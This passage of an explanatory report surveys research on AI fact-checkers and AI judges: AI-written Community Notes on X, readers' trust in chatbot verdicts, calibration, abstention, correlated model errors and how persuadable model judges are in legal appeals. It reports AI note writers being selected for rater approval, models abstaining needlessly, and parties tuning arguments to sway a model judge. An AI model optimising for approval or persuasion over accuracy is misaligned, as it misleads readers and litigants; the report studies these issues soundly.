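If left-leaning raters like a note and right-leaning raters reject it, its slant explains the ratings, so its helpfulness score stays low. A note gets a high score only if raters like it more than their viewpoints would predict.

Li and Bakker (2026), in *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild*, tested an AI writer they had built. It searched the web and X, decided whether there was enough evidence for a note, and wrote one if there was. Between November 2025 and January 2026, it submitted 1,614 notes on 1,597 posts. People wrote 1,332 notes on the same posts.

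| Measure | AI notes | Human notes |
|---|---|---|
| Rated helpful, so X displayed them | 13.07% | 18.02% |
| Rated not helpful | 1.12% | 4.13% |
| Median number of ratings | 22 | 51 |
| Average helpfulness score | 0.25 | 0.24 |
| Average score from people who rated every note on the post | 0.21 | 0.18 |

In the raw figures, human notes were more likely than AI notes to reach the public. But X let AI writers see a post only after enough users had flagged it, while people could write a note immediately. On posts with both kinds of note, 66% of the human notes came first. Early notes are visible for longer and collect more ratings.

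The number of ratings matters because X's method moves every score towards zero, especially the scores of notes with few ratings. Suppose, for illustration, that the effect is the same as adding ten neutral ratings to each note, and that raters like two notes equally, by 0.4 more than predicted. The note with 22 ratings would score 0.4 × 22/32 = 0.28, and the one with 51 ratings would score 0.4 × 51/61 = 0.33.

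Li and Bakker tried to make the comparison fairer by recalculating the scores using only people who had rated every note on a post. The AI notes then scored significantly higher. They also qualified for display slightly more often (2.4% versus 1.9%), but that difference could be due to chance. Both rates are very low because the restriction removed most of the ratings.

The researchers also analysed all 108,169 individual ratings, scored as 1 for helpful, 0.5 for somewhat helpful and 0 for not helpful. They conclude that raters across the political spectrum preferred the AI notes. Their own estimates show a much weaker preference on the right:

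AI advantage = 0.104 − 0.087x − 0.190x²

Here x is the rater's viewpoint, which is negative on the left and positive on the right. The advantage is about 10 points out of 100 both for a rater in the centre and at x = −0.5, but only 1 point at x = 0.5. Beyond about 0.55, raters prefer the human notes. When Li and Bakker instead sorted raters into three groups, the advantage was about 10 points for neutral and left-leaning raters and 1 point for right-leaning ones.

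The AI writer did best on health and conspiracy theories, where good sources are easy to find, and had little or no advantage on posts about AI-generated content. Raters tended to describe its notes as more neutral and better sourced. The study compared how people rated the notes, so it did not directly measure whether they were true.

### X's own AI writer

The largest AI writer now belongs to SpaceXAI, the company behind Grok. Miller, Baxter and colleagues (2026), in *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes*, describe how their Community Writer performed in June 2026. All six authors work on Community Notes at SpaceXAI, so they have an interest in showing the system works. They published the writer's code, and X publishes the notes and ratings, so outsiders can check much of what they report.

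The Community Writer proposed 41% of all notes on X and produced 52% of those that raters found helpful, which makes its notes about 1.6 times as likely to be displayed as everyone else's. AI writers' combined share of helpful notes had been much smaller a few months earlier, at 11% in December 2025 and about 18% in early January 2026, according to Indicator, a publication about online deception.

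Timing may explain part of this success. The Community Writer submitted the first note on 60% of the posts where it competed with other writers, so it often had the early exposure that Li and Bakker's writer lacked. It also tracks ratings as they arrive and deletes notes unlikely to succeed.

Miller and colleagues argue that AI notes add to human ones. They point out that 42% of posts with a helpful note had only AI notes, which they take to mean that people did not feel the need to write an alternative. But some people might have written a note if the model had not written one first.

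The Community Writer aims directly at raters' approval. For each post, it asks two versions of Grok for up to three notes each. Another model selects the note from each version that raters are most likely to find helpful, and further checks assess its quality and sources. X also gives successful writers a larger daily allowance, based on

hit rate = (helpful notes − unhelpful notes) / all notes counted

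If 15 of a writer's 100 notes are helpful and 5 are unhelpful, the writer has a hit rate of 10% and may submit up to 50 notes a day. At a hit rate of 20%, the limit is 500.

This resembles how Khan and colleagues selected debaters' arguments for their power to convince a judge. An AI writer is therefore rewarded for being persuasive, and whether it also becomes more accurate depends on the raters. Support from people with opposing views is harder to win than support from one side, and contributors can follow a note's links. Miller and colleagues cite a study that found 97% of a sample of notes about COVID-19 and vaccines entirely accurate, but those notes were written before AI writers existed.

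An automatic check may guarantee little. One of X's entry tests requires at least 95% of a new writer's links to lead to a working page, so a link to a page that contradicts the note would pass.

### Working with contributors, or replacing them

In February 2026, X introduced Collaborative Notes. When an experienced contributor flags a post, Grok drafts a note on it. Others rate the draft and suggest changes, and Grok selects which suggestions to adopt. *How Human Feedback Shapes AI-generated Community Notes* (De, Slaughter and colleagues, 2026) analysed 19,146 versions of such notes on 10,600 posts. Grok was most likely to adopt factual corrections and extra context, and it rarely adopted opinions about whether a post needed a note.

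The suggestions generally made notes more helpful, especially when they challenged the draft's main claim. But X displayed Collaborative Notes less often than notes written only by people or only by AI. De and colleagues attribute this largely to a shortage of ratings. Collaborative Notes also mostly covered posts that had no other note, and those posts may have been less visible or harder to check.

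Notes are still uncommon on false posts, even with AI note writers. *NewsGuard Says X Left 93.1% of False Midterm Claims Unflagged* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that in October 2026 NewsGuard found notes on only 13, or 6.9%, of the posts it had identified as spreading false claims about the American midterm elections. Wack and Warren found almost the same share, 7.0%, for posts Grok judged false at the start of the year, but the two sets of posts are too different to show that the share stayed the same in between.

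Grok may also have drawn volunteers away from Community Notes. Indicator describes a study by Zhou and Hou, who used the three months before Grok's arrival to project how activity would have developed without it. Requests, contributors, new notes and ratings all fell below the projection over the next three months. Three months is a short basis for a projection, and another change on X that spring could have caused the shortfall. Renault and colleagues also saw fewer proposed notes after Grok arrived but do not claim Grok was the cause.

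Bobek and colleagues found no sign of substitution on individual posts. Posts that attracted more questions to Grok were neither more nor less likely to receive a helpful note once the researchers accounted for the posts' popularity and subject. This does not rule out a general decline in note-writing, since a volunteer who loses interest because of Grok would stop writing notes altogether, including on posts that nobody asked Grok about.

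### How verdicts change what readers believe

A public verdict is useful only if it helps readers tell true claims from false ones. Researchers often call this ability *discernment*, the reader's counterpart to a verifier's discriminability, and measure it as belief in true headlines minus belief in false ones. A fact-checker that lowers both by the same amount makes readers more sceptical without improving their discernment.

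*Fact-checking information from large language models can decrease headline discernment* (DeVerna, Yan and colleagues, 2024) reports an early experiment that tested ChatGPT's verdicts. According to PsyPost's *ChatGPT fact checks can reduce trust in accurate headlines, study finds*, the experiment used 40 political headlines, half of them true. Participants judged either whether each headline was accurate or whether they would share it. Some saw no fact-checks, some saw ChatGPT's, some could choose whether to see ChatGPT's, and some saw fact-checks by people.

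ChatGPT identified most of the false headlines, but its verdicts did not reliably improve participants' discernment. When it wrongly called a true headline false, people believed that headline less. The study first appeared in 2023 and tested a model that is now very old, but it still shows that a high score on false claims does not guarantee that readers will benefit.

Later experiments found larger benefits. Renault and colleagues showed 1,592 Americans fact-checks written by models. The fact-checks made participants' beliefs more accurate, by about as much as professional fact-checks had in earlier studies. Republicans and Democrats responded differently to a fact-check when they knew it came from Grok, but not when they knew it came from Perplexity. Some participants were therefore judging the fact-checks partly by Grok's public image.

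*On the Effectiveness of Fact Checking Information* (He, Horne and Nevo, 2026) tested whether a chatbot's political slant has a similar effect. The study used two versions of GPT-5.1 with web search. One was told to reflect left-leaning views and could search only left-leaning news sites, and the other was its right-leaning counterpart. Both began with a verdict of true, false or unverifiable, then explained it in under 300 words and cited sources.

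The 705 participants rated how much they trusted political headlines, discussed each headline with a chatbot, and rated it again. In the first experiment everyone used both chatbots, and in the second each participant chose one. The researchers did not tell participants that the chatbots had political leanings. They did show them examples of the news outlets each chatbot would use.

Correct verdicts raised trust in true headlines and lowered trust in false ones, even when the chatbot's politics differed from the participant's. The chatbot's perceived politics affected the size of the change only for true headlines that were politically distant from the participant. For example, a right-leaning chatbot confirming a true right-leaning headline would raise a left-wing participant's trust in it less than a moderate-seeming chatbot would.

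The two studies' results may differ because Grok is a familiar brand with a famous owner, while He and colleagues' chatbots were new to everyone. Readers may react more to what they already think of a bot than to the slant of its answer. He and colleagues also compared each person's ratings before and after the conversation, so some of the change might come from asking people to reconsider.

Participants also changed their trust in headlines when the chatbot was wrong or could not reach a verdict. Jones and colleagues' students likewise could not tell a reliable assistant from an unreliable one without feedback. Users on X are in a similar position, because Grok usually answers without naming a source and nobody tells them whether the answer was right. Community Notes, by contrast, have to satisfy raters who may recognise an error.

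These experiments measured beliefs immediately after people read a verdict, which the researchers had paid or invited them to do. Neither Bobek and colleagues nor Wack and Warren could observe whether the users who asked Grok believed its answers. Users who ask Grok to embarrass the person who posted a claim may accept only the verdict they wanted, but those with sincere doubts may be easier to persuade than the average participant. Researchers could measure the effect on X by asking users how likely they think a post is to be true before Grok answers, and again a few days later.

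## How many of a verifier's verdicts can be trusted, and when should it pass a claim to a person?

If Grok's verdicts are roughly right, about half of the posts that X users ask it to check are false. If a platform ran the same model on every new post, a much smaller share of the posts would probably be false. A much larger share of the model's "false" verdicts would then be wrong, even if it judged true and false posts as accurately as before.

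Suppose a verifier flags 80% of false claims and wrongly flags 10% of true ones. The table shows the results for 10,000 claims if 48.6% of them are false, which is the share Grok judged false, and if 5% are.

| | 48.6% of claims are false | 5% of claims are false |
|---|---|---|
| False claims flagged | 3,888 of 4,860 | 400 of 500 |
| True claims flagged | 514 of 5,140 | 950 of 9,500 |
| Share of flags that are right | 88% (3,888 of 4,402) | 30% (400 of 1,350) |
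| Share of unflagged claims that are true | 83% | 99% |
| Accuracy | 85% | 90% |

Accuracy is higher in the second column, although seven flags in ten are wrong there. The difference comes from the *base rate*, the share of false claims among all the claims a verifier receives. In general,

share of flags that are right = b × s / (b × s + (1 − b) × w)

where b is the base rate, s is the share of false claims that the verifier flags, and w is the share of true claims that it wrongly flags. The likelihood ratio of a flag is s/w, here 8. For 90% of flags to be right at a base rate of 5%, the ratio would have to be 171. A verifier that still caught 80% of false claims could then wrongly flag fewer than 1 true claim in 200.

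Flags that are mostly wrong can still help a human reviewer. At the 5% base rate, a reviewer who reads only the flagged claims will find that 3 in 10 are false, compared with 1 in 20 among all claims. If the platform published the same flags as automatic verdicts, it would label 950 true claims as false.

### Confidence and calibration

The formula gives the average reliability of flags. To decide which claims to pass to a person, a system also needs some sign of which verdicts are likely to be wrong. The simplest way to get one is to ask the model for its confidence in each verdict. A model is *calibrated* if its confidence matches its accuracy, so that about 80% of the verdicts it gives with 80% confidence are correct. Researchers usually measure calibration by grouping verdicts by confidence and averaging the gap between confidence and accuracy across the groups.

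Good calibration is not enough, however, to show which verdicts a person should check. A model that is right 70% of the time and always reports 70% confidence is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence is the same whether a verdict is right or wrong.

*Fact-Checking with Large Language Models via Probabilistic Certainty and Consistency* (Wang, Khalid and colleagues, 2026) tested the stated confidence of five models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro, on three sets of claims. The average gap between confidence and accuracy was 20 to 47 percentage points. The researchers proposed two other signals, certainty and consistency. *Certainty* is normally the difference between the probabilities that the model assigns to answering "true" and "false". To measure *consistency*, they have the model write some explanations assuming the claim is true and others assuming it is false. A second model estimates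 how much these contradict each other, and consistency is 1 minus the average contradiction. For example, a model that has learned that Canberra is the capital of Australia will mention Canberra even when told to assume that the capital is Sydney, so its explanations will largely agree.

The two signals determine what the system does next:

| | High consistency | Low consistency |
|---|---|---|
| High certainty | Answers without searching | Searches for the point on which its explanations conflict |
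| Low certainty | Works out what information is missing and searches for it | Searches repeatedly, reviewing the evidence each time |

On claims that require several facts from Wikipedia, this system with GPT-4o reached an F1 of 0.76 for false claims, compared with 0.68 for the best of four earlier systems. A score combining certainty and consistency was better calibrated than stated confidence in all 15 combinations of model and dataset, but it was still off by 13 to 33 points. Consistency alone did better than the combined score in 9 of the 15, which weakens the researchers' conclusion that the two signals work best together.

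None of the four routes passes the claim to a person. The riskiest is probably the one without a search, because a model that has learned a common misconception can be certain and consistent about it. The method also needs access to the model's probabilities, which some providers do not offer. Its fixed thresholds may not suit other models or subjects.

### Deciding fewer claims

A system can also decline to give a verdict, which is called *abstention*, and leave the claim to a person or another check. Raising the confidence needed for a verdict reduces the share of claims the system decides. If the system is more often right when it is more confident, raising this threshold also reduces the error rate among the claims it decides.

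The best threshold for referring a claim to a person depends on how the harm from a wrong verdict compares with the cost of a human review. If the harm is ten times the cost, the system should refer any claim on which its chance of error is above 10%, assuming that the reviewer gets it right. Reviewers' time is scarce, and false claims are cheap to produce. In *VEX-Bench*, Huang, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that even automated checking of AI-generated false articles cost 3 to 169 times as much as generating them.

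Jung, Brahman and Choi (2024), in *Trust or Escalate*, showed how to choose a threshold with a statistical guarantee. Their system judges which of two texts people would prefer. It starts with a cheap model, passes the comparison to a stronger one if the first is not confident enough, and abstains if none of them is. The user sets a target, and the guarantee has the form

P(model agrees with people, given that it decides) ≥ target

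To set the thresholds, the researchers compare the models' judgements with people's on a few hundred examples. They begin with a very strict threshold and loosen it step by step. At each step they calculate the highest plausible rate of disagreement given the number of examples, and stop before it exceeds the limit. The procedure is designed to meet the target in at least 90% of cases.

On real conversations with chatbots, GPT-4 agreed with people about 78% of the time when it judged every pair. With a target of 80% agreement, the system decided about 79% of the pairs, and with a target of 85%, it decided 63%. It met the 85% target in 91% of 1,000 trials. GPT-4 alone met the target in only 54% of trials when the researchers chose the loosest threshold that met the target on the examples, without a safety margin.

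A strict guarantee requires many examples. To be 90% confident that a verifier's error rate is below 5%, a deployer would need to see it decide 45 claims without a mistake (0.95^45 ≈ 0.10). For an error rate below 1%, the deployer would need to see 230.

### What the guarantee assumes

Jung and colleagues' method guarantees agreement with people's preferences, which can differ from the truth. Using it for fact-checking would require examples with reliable verdicts. People agreed with one another less on the pairs the system declined to judge (82%) than on those it judged (90%), so passing a hard case to a single reviewer may not settle it.

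The guarantee also assumes that future cases resemble the examples. Suppose a verifier is wrong on 4% of the text claims it decides and 30% of the video claims. If 5% of the claims it decides are about videos, its overall error rate is

0.95 × 4% + 0.05 × 30% = 5.3%

If a war breaks out and half of the claims are about videos, the error rate rises to 17%, even though the verifier and its threshold haven't changed. A change in the base rate can also make verdicts less reliable. In the earlier example, it reduced the share of correct flags from 88% to 30%.

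Jung and colleagues tested their method on new cases by setting the threshold with answers from some chatbots and applying it to answers from others, and the guarantee held. But the questions still came from the same website, so we can infer little about what would happen if a verifier trained on health claims began to receive claims about a war.

### Whether models abstain on the right claims

Abstention helps only if the system declines claims it would have got wrong. *Calibrated Selective Fact-Checking via Evidence Chain Evaluation* (Yang, 2026) tested a system based on GPT-5.4 that could answer "uncertain". It decided 89 of 95 claims and got 87 right, or 97.8%. The same model with ordinary web search decided all 95 and got 93 right. Both made two mistakes, so the six abstentions gave a reviewer more work without reducing the number of errors. The claims were so easy that the test had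 little chance of showing the safety benefit Yang attributes to abstention.

In *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?*, Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues (2026) gave several open models the same prepared evidence for 300 harder claims from AVeriTeC. A model with 9 billion parameters judged 186 claims correctly, while a 27-billion-parameter model from the same family judged 156 correctly. The larger models declined to decide far more often but were no more accurate when they did decide.

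When the researchers replaced the relevant evidence with passages about other claims, their systems still reached a verdict on 7% to 14% of the claims. Some of these verdicts may have been correct answers from memory, but the supplied evidence supported none of them.

Training models to reason at length may make them worse at abstaining. *Solving versus Verifying* (2026) cites AbstentionBench, a test of 20 models on unanswerable questions, in which such training reduced performance at abstaining by 24% on average. The paper's remedy for tax problems was to run a separate check for contradictions alongside the model's answer and withhold the answer if the check finds one. A deployer could similarly make the decision to abstain a separate step.

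### Several models instead of one

If three verifiers each err 20% of the time and their errors are independent, a majority vote is wrong only when at least two of them err:

3 × 0.2² × 0.8 + 0.2³ = 0.104

The error rate falls from 20% to 10.4%. If the three always err on the same claims, it stays at 20%.

Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, measured where real models fall between these extremes. If two models wrongly accept shares p₁ and p₂ of the false claims, and their errors have a correlation of r, the share that both accept is

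p₁ × p₂ + r × √(p₁(1 − p₁) × p₂(1 − p₂))

If two verifiers each accept 20% of false claims and their errors are independent, both will accept 4% of false claims. If their errors have a correlation of 0.25, about what the researchers found for the models' answers, both will accept 0.04 + 0.25 × 0.16 = 8%, twice as many.

The study covered 15 open models with 1.7 to 405 billion parameters, which answered without reasoning first. After the researchers corrected for the models' tendency to answer "yes", 8% to 37% of the claims that a typical pair of models both accepted were false on three of the five datasets. About half of all the claims in those tests were false, so a smaller share of the accepted claims would be false on a platform where most claims are true.

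Pairing models from different developers did little to reduce the share of false claims that both accepted. The tests used *probes*, simple classifiers that predict whether a claim is true from a model's internal activity. With one kind of probe, errors were less correlated in pairs from different families than in pairs from the same family (0.26 compared with 0.36), but the share of false claims that both accepted was only slightly lower (8.9% compared with 9.8%). With another kind, the share was slightly higher for pairs from different families (8.9% compared with 8.4%).

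Larger panels also gain less than their size suggests. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, gave nine models from seven developers pairs of sentences and asked whether the first supported the second, contradicted it or did neither. This is close to what a verifier does with evidence. The effective number of independent votes is

k / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

where k is the number of models and r is the average correlation between their errors. With nine models and a correlation of 0.391, it is 9 / 4.128, or about 2.2. Even an unlimited number of models with that correlation would be worth only about 2.6 independent votes.

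On the main set of 1,000 items, the panel's majority was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for the best single model and about 94% expected from nine independent judges of the same quality. All nine models agreed on 319 items and were wrong on 9.1% of those. Asking the models to reason step by step made their errors more alike. Many items were ambiguous to people, so some of the errors are debatable, but even on items where at least 80% of people agreed, the nine models were equivalent to only 2.7 independent votes.

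The panel's vote scored about 4.5 points above the nine models' average of 67.5%, so it would have helped someone who did not know which model was best. On two other sets of sentence pairs, the best model beat the panel by 2.5 and 6.5 points.

*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found the same problem on multiple-choice legal questions. A vote of 15 models was right 84.3% of the time, compared with 90.5% for the best model. At least one model answered correctly on 98.4% of the questions, but the models that were wrong usually chose the same wrong option. Better models may not solve this, since *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate models shared more of their errors.

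Another option is to ask one model several times. Pavlíček and colleagues had the 9-billion-parameter model judge each claim five times, with the evidence in a different order each time, and taking the majority verdict raised the number of correct verdicts from 186 to 196. They also tried a more elaborate procedure in which models quote evidence for and against the claim, another model audits the quotations, and a program derives a verdict or abstains. Using this procedure's verdict when it reached one, and the original verdict otherwise, gave 195 correct verdicts with a similar amount of computation. The procedure's verdicts were no more reliable with a larger auditor or one from a different developer.

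Using several models may be more helpful for deciding when to involve a person than for reaching a verdict by majority vote. In Kohli's test, the majority verdict was right on 90.9% of items when all nine models agreed and on 63.1% when they did not. A system that decided only the unanimous items would have made far fewer errors, but it would have passed 68% of items to a person.

### Five models on the same claims

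The fact-checking company Lenz has measured how often such a rule would send real claims to a person. It published the first version of *Beyond Benchmarks* in May 2026 and a second, with newer models, in August. For each version, it gave five AI systems 1,000 recent claims from its users.

| | May 2026 | August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Claims with five usable verdicts | 1,000 | 997 |
| All five agreed | 328 (33%) | 365 (37%) |
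| At least one differed | 672 (67%) | 632 (63%) |
| Verdicts two or more categories apart | 343 (34%) | 232 (23%) |
| At least one "true" and one "false" | 211 (21%) | 34 (3%) |

The May and August versions used different methods, so they do not show that models came to agree more over that period. In May, the models gave one-word answers from a choice of four labels, and only two of the five could search the web. In August, they had five labels, gave reasons, and could all search. The May panel also had only four different models, because it included Gemini 3 Pro twice, with and without search. In August, Claude Fable 5 gave no valid answer to 145 claims, and Lenz used Claude Opus 4.8's verdicts for 142 of them.

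Lenz argues that only one label can be correct, so at least one model must be wrong whenever they disagree. This is too strict for labels with blurred boundaries. In 400 of the 632 disagreements in August, the verdicts were only one step apart, such as "true" and "mostly true". Lenz did not have people label the claims, so the test can't show which models were right, or how often all five were wrong together. Lenz also has an interest in the result, since doubts about individual chatbots could bring it customers. It has published the verdicts for others to check, and does not claim that its own service is more accurate.

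The August version also asked the five models to rate their confidence from 1 to 10, and 76% of the ratings were 9 or 10. A single high rating is therefore not very informative, but the lowest of the five ratings for a claim helped to predict large disagreements, in which verdicts were two or more categories apart. These occurred on only 3% of claims where every model gave at least 9, and on 54% of claims where at least one model gave 6 or less. Referring every claim with a rating below 9 to a person would catch all but about 14 of the 232 large disagreements, but the person would have to check 546 of the 997 claims.

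### What to measure before relying on a verifier

A deployer should first estimate the base rate by having people check a random sample of the claims the verifier will receive. Claims that users report and posts that a platform scans automatically need separate samples, because their base rates may differ greatly.

The rate of wrongly flagged true claims and the rate of missed false claims also need separate measurements. To estimate a wrong-flag rate of about 10% to within 3 points, a deployer needs roughly 400 true claims. The miss rate is harder to measure when most claims are true. If 5% of claims are false, a deployer would need a random sample of about 8,000 to find 400 false ones. Checking only the claims the verifier flags takes less work, but it doesn't show how many false claims the verifier misses. Checking some unflagged claims helps only a little, since a person who checked 300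 of them in this example would expect to find three or four false ones. A practical solution is to add known false claims to the test.

Those claims should be recent, and ideally nobody has published a fact-check of them yet. Otherwise the verifier may look up the answer. Full Fact avoided this by questioning chatbots just before it published each article, and a deployer with its own fact-checkers could do the same. The deployer should repeat the test whenever the model, the search tool or the mix of claims changes.

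Finally, the deployer should run the same claims several times to see how much the verdicts vary by chance. Lenz could not measure this because it asked each model about each claim only once. The test should also include claims as users write them. Lenz rewrote its claims in neutral language before showing them to the models, so an angry post about Canadian authorities jailing Christians for quoting the Bible became a calm statement with a date.

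Gorbett and colleagues offer another check, which works without knowing the correct answers. The deployer asks two models about a claim, such as that 61 is smaller than 72, and separately about its opposite. If both models accept both statements, they share an error. The check misses errors when both models accept the false statement and reject the true one, so passing it does not prove that a verdict is right. But a claim should go to a person, however confident the model is, if the verdict changes when the question is repeated or harmlessly reworded, or if a model accepts both the claim and its opposite.

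## What are the risks of letting a model decide disputes?

A judge usually has to decide even when unsure, because the parties need an outcome that binds them both, whereas a verifier can decline to give a verdict. The people supplying the arguments also want to win, so a judge must hear both sides and give reasons that respond to their arguments, and in court the loser can usually appeal.

Many disputes depend on questions that no record can settle. Suppose a shopkeeper on Mill Road sues the council for lowering the speed limit without consulting residents. The police log shows how many crashes there were, but two competent lawyers could disagree about whether a notice on the council's website counts as consultation.

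A judge therefore has to be persuadable enough to give the parties a real hearing, but not so persuadable that the better advocate always wins, whatever the merits of the case. In *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models*, Suttle and Lillis tested how far the choice of advocate changes a model's decisions. Their study first appeared in April 2026, and they have since extended it.

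### How much the advocate matters

Suttle and Lillis used 15 appeals, five each from the US Courts of Appeals, the Court of Appeal of England and Wales, and the Irish Supreme Court. At least one judge had dissented in each appeal, a sign that competent lawyers could reach either answer. GPT-4o, GPT-5.1, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5 acted as advocates. Each model argued both sides of every case, and together they wrote 1,200 arguments of up to 300 words each.

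In each trial, a model judge received a summary of the facts, the central legal question and one argument for each side, each from a different advocate. It had to decide the case as a court in that country would. The researchers tested 20 judges in about 24,000 trials. Most of the judges were the same models run with more or less reasoning.

Each advocate argued for either side at random, so if advocacy made no difference, each would win about half the time. The researchers measured the departure from that:

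persuadability = |wins by A − wins by B| / (2 × number of trials)

If advocate A wins 75 of 100 trials, persuadability is (75 − 25) / 200 = 0.25. Adding 0.5 gives the stronger advocate's win rate, which is 75% here.

When the best advocate faced the worst, the best won 63% to 91% of the time, depending on the judge. Averaged over all pairs of advocates, the better one won 58% to 70% of the time. Chance accounts for a little of this, because the measured advantage cannot fall below zero. With about 100 trials per pair, even a judge that ignored the advocates would produce a win rate of about 54% for the better one.

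The table shows six of the judges. The last column comes from a separate test. In it, the judge first decided the case without any arguments and then, in a fresh conversation, read only an argument for the side it had decided against.

| Judge | Better advocate's win rate, most unequal pair | Decision changed when the two sides swapped places | Decision changed after a one-sided argument |
|---|---|---|---|
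| Gemini 3 Pro (3.1 Pro in the last two columns) | 67% | 11% | 7% |
| GPT-5.1 | 72% | 17% | 17% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 73% | 18% | 11% |
| Qwen3-32B | 82% | 26% | 93% |
| DeepSeek 3.1, without reasoning | 90% | 16% | 76% |
| GPT-5-nano, minimal reasoning | 63% | 58% | 82% |

The most unequal pair was usually GPT-5.1 against GPT-4o, which is about a year and a half older. A party could therefore be at a serious disadvantage just by using an outdated model.

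GPT-5-nano was the least affected by the choice of advocate, probably because it was deciding almost at random. Its decision changed in 58% of trials when the two sides swapped places. Gemini was also hard to persuade, but it rarely changed its decision in either of the other tests, which suggests that its decisions depended on the case.

The one-sided test matters for disputes in which one party never replies. Qwen3-32B abandoned its own view in 93% of those trials. Claude Sonnet did so in 11%, but this rose to 55% when the conversation included its earlier decision before the argument against it. If a losing party could ask the same model to reconsider, merely objecting might reverse the result.

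Suttle and Lillis conclude that the order of the arguments has a significant effect on the decisions. For some judges, ordinary inconsistency could explain the changes, although a party could lose for either reason. Without any arguments, Gemini 3.1 Pro gave its usual answer 92% of the time, so two runs on the same case would disagree between 8% and 15% of the time, depending on how the unusual answers were spread across the cases. The 11% of its decisions that changed in the table is within that range. Claude Sonnet gave its usual answer 97% of the time, so two runs would disagree at most 6% of the time, and the 18% of its decisions that changed shows a real effect of order.

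### What the winning arguments had in common

An advocate may improve the decision by finding a better legal point, but not by presenting the same points more fluently. To separate these effects, Suttle and Lillis had GPT-4o and GPT-5.1 each argue against itself, and gave one side a summary of the arguments from the real case. Across four judges, the side with the real arguments won more often in all eight match-ups, winning 51% to 68% of trials. Legal content seems to matter, although only one of the eight results was statistically significant on its own.

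Giving every advocate the real arguments barely narrowed the gaps between them. Much of GPT-5.1's advantage probably came from how it selected, ordered or expressed its points.

In 34 of 40 comparisons, the choice of advocate mattered less in Irish cases than in American ones. The researchers read this as further evidence that legal content matters, since models contain more information about American law and should be better at recognising a good argument about it. But with only five cases from each country, the difference could come from the particular cases chosen.

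Arguments based mainly on the wording of a law did better than those based mainly on its purpose. GPT-5.1 relied mainly on purpose in 36% of its arguments, compared with 55% to 66% for the other advocates. This does not prove that arguing from purpose is a mistake, because an advocate may turn to purpose when the wording favours the other side. The categories are also uncertain, because Claude Sonnet 4.5 assigned them and matched the human reference label for the main argument in only half of a sample of 50.

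For comparison with the model judges, two law graduates read 180 pairs of arguments, each pair for the same side of the same case, and chose the argument more likely to persuade a judge. They agreed on only 100 pairs (kappa 0.116). Both preferred GPT-5.1's arguments overall, as the model judges did. But the model judges consistently ranked GPT-4o last, while one graduate ranked Gemini last and the other Claude.

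Suttle and Lillis infer that model judges respond to some features that the graduates did not value. This is plausible but weakly supported. Each advocate appeared in 90 of the pairs, so its win rate has a margin of error of about ten points, and GPT-4o's rates were 44% and 49%. Two graduates who rarely agree are also a poor substitute for experienced judges. No human judges decided the same cases, so we can't tell whether they would have been harder to sway than the models.

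### Models and human judges on the same cases

Two other experiments do compare models with human judges. In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2026) gave GPT-4o a war crimes appeal that 31 US federal judges had decided in an earlier study. The case had four versions, in which the defendant was either remorseful or openly contemptuous of the court, and precedent supported either upholding the conviction or overturning it.

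When precedent supported the conviction, the judges upheld it every time for the unsympathetic defendant but 40% of the time for the sympathetic one. GPT-4o upheld it in 49 of 50 runs, regardless of how sympathetic the defendant was. This counts in the model's favour, because the defendant's later remorse had little or no bearing on the legal question.

GPT-4o was less faithful to precedent than that result suggests. The published differences and effect sizes imply that it still upheld the conviction about 76% of the time when precedent pointed the other way. Posner and Saran acknowledge that it may have been biased towards affirming, which would disadvantage anyone who appealed. The comparison is also limited because there were only about eight judges for each version, and GPT-4o worked from summaries of two long documents that the judges could read in full.

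The second experiment used a newer model and a more ordinary case. Posner and Saran (2026), in *Silicon Formalism*, asked GPT-5 which state's law applied to a car accident. A court had assessed the passenger's pain and suffering at $750,000. Kansas capped such damages at $250,000, while Nebraska had no cap. GPT-5 chose the legally correct state in all 200 runs, and Gemini 3 Pro also had a perfect score. The 61 federal judges who had taken the same test were right 52% of the time.

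Neither GPT-5 nor the judges favoured the more sympathetic party, but the judges seem to have disliked the cap. They applied it in 31% of their cases, although the law required it in 46%.

Some decisions that the experiment counts as judges' errors may have been legitimate. Half of the versions used a firm rule, that the law of the place of the accident applies, and judges followed it 77% of the time on average. The other versions used a flexible standard, the law of the state with the "most significant relationship" to the case, which judges followed 45% of the time on average. A judge who used that flexibility to compensate a badly injured passenger in full may have been acting within the standard. Posner and Saran also suggest that judges may help the law to develop, and keep public support for it, when they depart from its letter to reach a just result.

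GPT-5's perfect score shows only that it was reliable on one legal problem. The same researchers wrote the briefs for both sides, so the test did not measure what happens when one side has a better advocate. In the harder appeals that Suttle and Lillis used, GPT-5.1 sided with the better advocate 72% of the time.

Good performance on one kind of legal test may not carry over to another. In *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad, Based on AI Attempting the Exam* (2025), models that are now out of date did fairly well in preliminary tests, but none passed the qualifying exam for Poland's National Appeal Chamber. Posner and Saran cite an experiment in which some older models were asked the same legal questions repeatedly and gave inconsistent answers to up to half of them.

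### Writing for the judge

Suppose an insurer and its customers dispute 1,000 finely balanced cases, and each side should win half on the merits. If GPT-5.1 argues for the insurer, GPT-4o argues for the customers and Claude Sonnet judges, the insurer would win about 730, or 230 more than it should. All the advocates in the experiment were models, so a human lawyer might gain more or less than this.

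Better models could also reduce inequality. A good model could greatly help a customer who cannot afford a lawyer and might have no advocate today. The judges found Claude and Gemini about equally persuasive, so two parties with different but comparable models could compete on fairly equal terms.

Parties could also tailor their arguments to a particular model. Lawyers already study how individual judges think, but they can't test their arguments on the judge before the hearing. A party with access to the model could test drafts on it repeatedly in private and submit whichever won most often. Khan and colleagues selected arguments for debaters in much the same way, and X's AI writer selects notes that raters are likely to approve.

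Those examples show that the technique is feasible, but they don't show that parties to disputes use it. A court could make the technique harder to use by choosing at random from several models or by keeping its choice secret. But secrecy would make it harder for the losing party to investigate whether the model was biased.

### The same error in every case

Suppose the same question about a consumer law arises in 500 disputes, and 50 judges each decide ten of them. If five judges misread the law, they decide 50 disputes wrongly. If a single model decides all the disputes and misreads the law, it could get all 500 wrong.

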